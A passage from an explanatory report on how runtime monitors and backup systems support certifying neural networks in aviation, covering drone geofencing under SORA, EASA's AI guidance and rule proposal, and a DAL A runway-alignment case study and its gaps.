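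Civil aviation also uses a form of runtime assurance for satellite navigation, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and the time. With a fifth, it can check whether the measured distances are consistent and warn the crew if they are not. This works because geometry determines which distances are consistent, an advantage that a monitor for camera images usually lacks.

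### Drones that must stay inside a fixed area

Drone rules go furthest in letting a simple guard replace evidence about the autopilot. European operators assess riskier flights with a method called SORA (specific operations risk assessment). It defines an operational volume, where the drone may fly, and a buffer around it, where a failing drone may come down. If a runaway drone could reach a crowd, for example, version 2.0 of SORA sets three conditions:

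- The drone leaves the operational volume less than once in 10,000 flight hours.
- No single failure can take it beyond the buffer.
- Software whose errors could directly take it beyond the buffer follows a recognised development standard.

Suppose a separate unit with its own position sensor and battery cuts the motors when the drone crosses the edge of the operational volume. Ignoring air resistance, a drone travelling at 15 m/s at a height of 100 m then falls for about 4.5 s and lands up to 68 m from where the motors stopped. If the unit takes half a second to react, the buffer outside the volume must be at least 75 m wide.

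An autopilot error alone can no longer take the drone beyond the buffer, so the third condition applies to the cut-off unit instead. The autopilot can therefore be a neural network that no standard covers. The cut-off unit needs only the positions of the drone and the boundary, so its code can be short enough to prove correct.

The first condition still limits how often the autopilot may stray. Showing by testing alone that it strays no more than once in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 failure-free hours. A second guard that turns the drone back before it reaches the edge can reduce this testing. If the guard fails one time in 100, and not for the same reason as the autopilot, the autopilot may stray up to once in 100 hours, which takes 300 failure-free hours to show.

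This relief depends on the ground below being empty. A cut-off unit that makes a drone fall is acceptable over a fenced field, but it would be useless on an aircraft with passengers. The rules also allow a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 100,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures of large aircraft.

### Where EASA gives relief

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper in March 2024 as non-binding guidance on what applicants should expect. Its central idea is learning assurance, an adapted form of design assurance that covers the data, the training and the verification of the trained network.

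EASA expects that developers will not always be able to meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability. It lets them compensate, within limits, by adding "safety risk mitigation", which includes monitoring the network's output and switching to a traditional backup system.

| Part of EASA's framework | Can a monitor and backup make up for gaps? |
|---|---|
| Learning assurance | Yes, for objectives that the developer can only partly meet |
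| Explainability | Yes, on the same terms |
| Safety assessment | No |
| Information security | No |
| Ethics assessment | No |

The developer must plan the work for all the other parts of the framework before deciding what risk remains. EASA expects developers to need mitigation more often as the network gains authority and takes on more critical functions. The safety assessment then covers the monitor and backup too, and may require them to be independent of the network.

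EASA will initially accept only applications whose learned parts contain nothing at DAL A or B, and it allows no reduction of the assurance level for items within those parts. Aircraft designers can normally lower an item's level if an independent item protects against its errors, much as designers can split an ASIL under ISO 26262. On a strict reading, a formally verified monitor cannot make a DAL A network acceptable by bringing it down to DAL C. EASA says it will revisit the limit as experience grows.

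EASA also departs from the usual practice of not assigning software a failure rate. If the safety assessment needs numbers, the developer must use the network's measured performance to estimate cautiously how often each kind of failure will occur, with a margin for the difference between performance on the training data and on new data. Under Littlewood and Rushby's argument, adding a monitor could allow the network a higher failure rate, but the applicant would have to persuade EASA to accept a probability of imperfection.

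A second kind of monitoring is part of the basic safety assessment. Developers are expected to detect when inputs fall outside the conditions the network was designed for, and to keep the aircraft safe when they do. EASA considers detection relatively simple for a few numerical inputs and much more complicated for images. The detectors for unfamiliar images described earlier performed poorly, which supports this view.

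### The European rule proposal

EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), it sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and by 10 September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

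In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the responsible person may be remote or absent. Issue 02 covered only systems in which a person can intervene in every decision. Without that person, safety depends more on the monitor and the fallback.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) states that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but that the effort should match both the risk and how much people rely on the system. Under this principle, an AI tool used on the ground may not need to be qualified if someone fully and independently checks its output. There would be a similar argument for easing the requirements on a neural network used in flight if a runtime monitor checked its every output, although EASA does not extend the principle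 that far.

### Steering by camera after landing

In 2020, Darren Cofer and colleagues at Collins Aerospace demonstrated runtime assurance for a neural network that uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. Their design followed the 2017 edition of the ASTM standard and used several kinds of monitor, with formally synthesised code for critical parts. It kept the aircraft safe even when the network was defective. This shows that the architecture can be built for a vision system, but such a demonstration cannot establish a failure rate.

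*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) examines what a certification argument would look like if such a network were rated DAL A, the most critical level. Its example is a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. The team, mostly from GE Aerospace, assumed DAL A to test its method on a hard case. The FAA sponsored the work, but the report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

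The system has three cameras, on the nose and both wings. Each feeds a perception unit, in which a filter rejects unsuitable images and a neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot.

The example network is very small. It reduces each image to 128 brightness values and has four layers, of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons. It was trained on 179,327 simulated images of one runway, taken from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna. The table gives its average error on new images, measured by combining the squared errors in distance and heading.

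| Training images | Afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Training on all four conditions helps greatly, but the nighttime error is still four to six times the daytime error. Better filtering would not remove this error, because night images are normal inputs for this network.

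### Why the errors had to be caught downstream

The safety argument uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't fit. Developers must show that the specified behaviour is what people want (Intent), that the product behaves as specified (Correctness), and that nothing else in it has an unacceptable effect (Innocuity). Developers can still use DO-178C and similar standards for the conventional parts of the aircraft.

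Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network. In ordinary software, an engineer can find code that no requirement calls for and remove it or show that it is harmless. Nobody can identify which of a network's weights are unnecessary to its requirements, so Paul and colleagues require developers to identify every way the network could contribute to a hazard and to control each one with a requirement.

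One of these hazards cannot be controlled inside the perception unit. The network may give a wrong answer when it receives an ordinary image unlike any it was trained on. The filter lets the image through because nothing is wrong with it. The unit cannot detect the error because it has no information about the runway beyond what the network learned. Paul and colleagues regard such errors as normal behaviour for a network, but classify them as failure conditions because they could lead to a crash.

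The check therefore has to happen downstream, where more information is available. The flight management system would have nothing to compare a single camera's answer with, so the team used three perception units and wrote a requirement that the system announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Paul and colleagues call this redundancy a "simple notional example" and note that there are other ways to catch the errors.

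The example has three serious gaps. First, the networks may be wrong together. Darkness affects all three cameras, and Gottschalk and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 even between networks with different views of the same object. If each unit were wrong on one landing in 10,000 with that correlation, any given pair would be wrong together on about one landing in 40,000, instead of one in 100 million if their errors were independent. Two units that made the same mistake could outvote the correct one, and if all three made it, there would be no alarm.

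Ten cycles may also be too long. The training images were taken once a second. If the cycles ran at that rate, an aircraft rolling at 30 m/s with a heading error of 2° would drift about 10 m sideways before the announcement, compared with half a metre at 20 cycles a second.

The third gap is that the check can report a failure but cannot steer the aircraft. The study's hazard analysis rates losing steering data as catastrophic, just like wrong data. A pilot who is watching can take over. In the version with nobody on board to intervene, the check only replaces one catastrophic failure with another unless the aircraft has a second way to find the centreline, such as a radio signal from the runway. That fallback would also need to meet DAL A.

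Paul and colleagues list as open questions how to estimate a network's failure probability, how to define an unsuitable image, and how to detect a network's failures reliably during operation. An applicant would have to answer all three before anyone could calculate whether such a system meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours.
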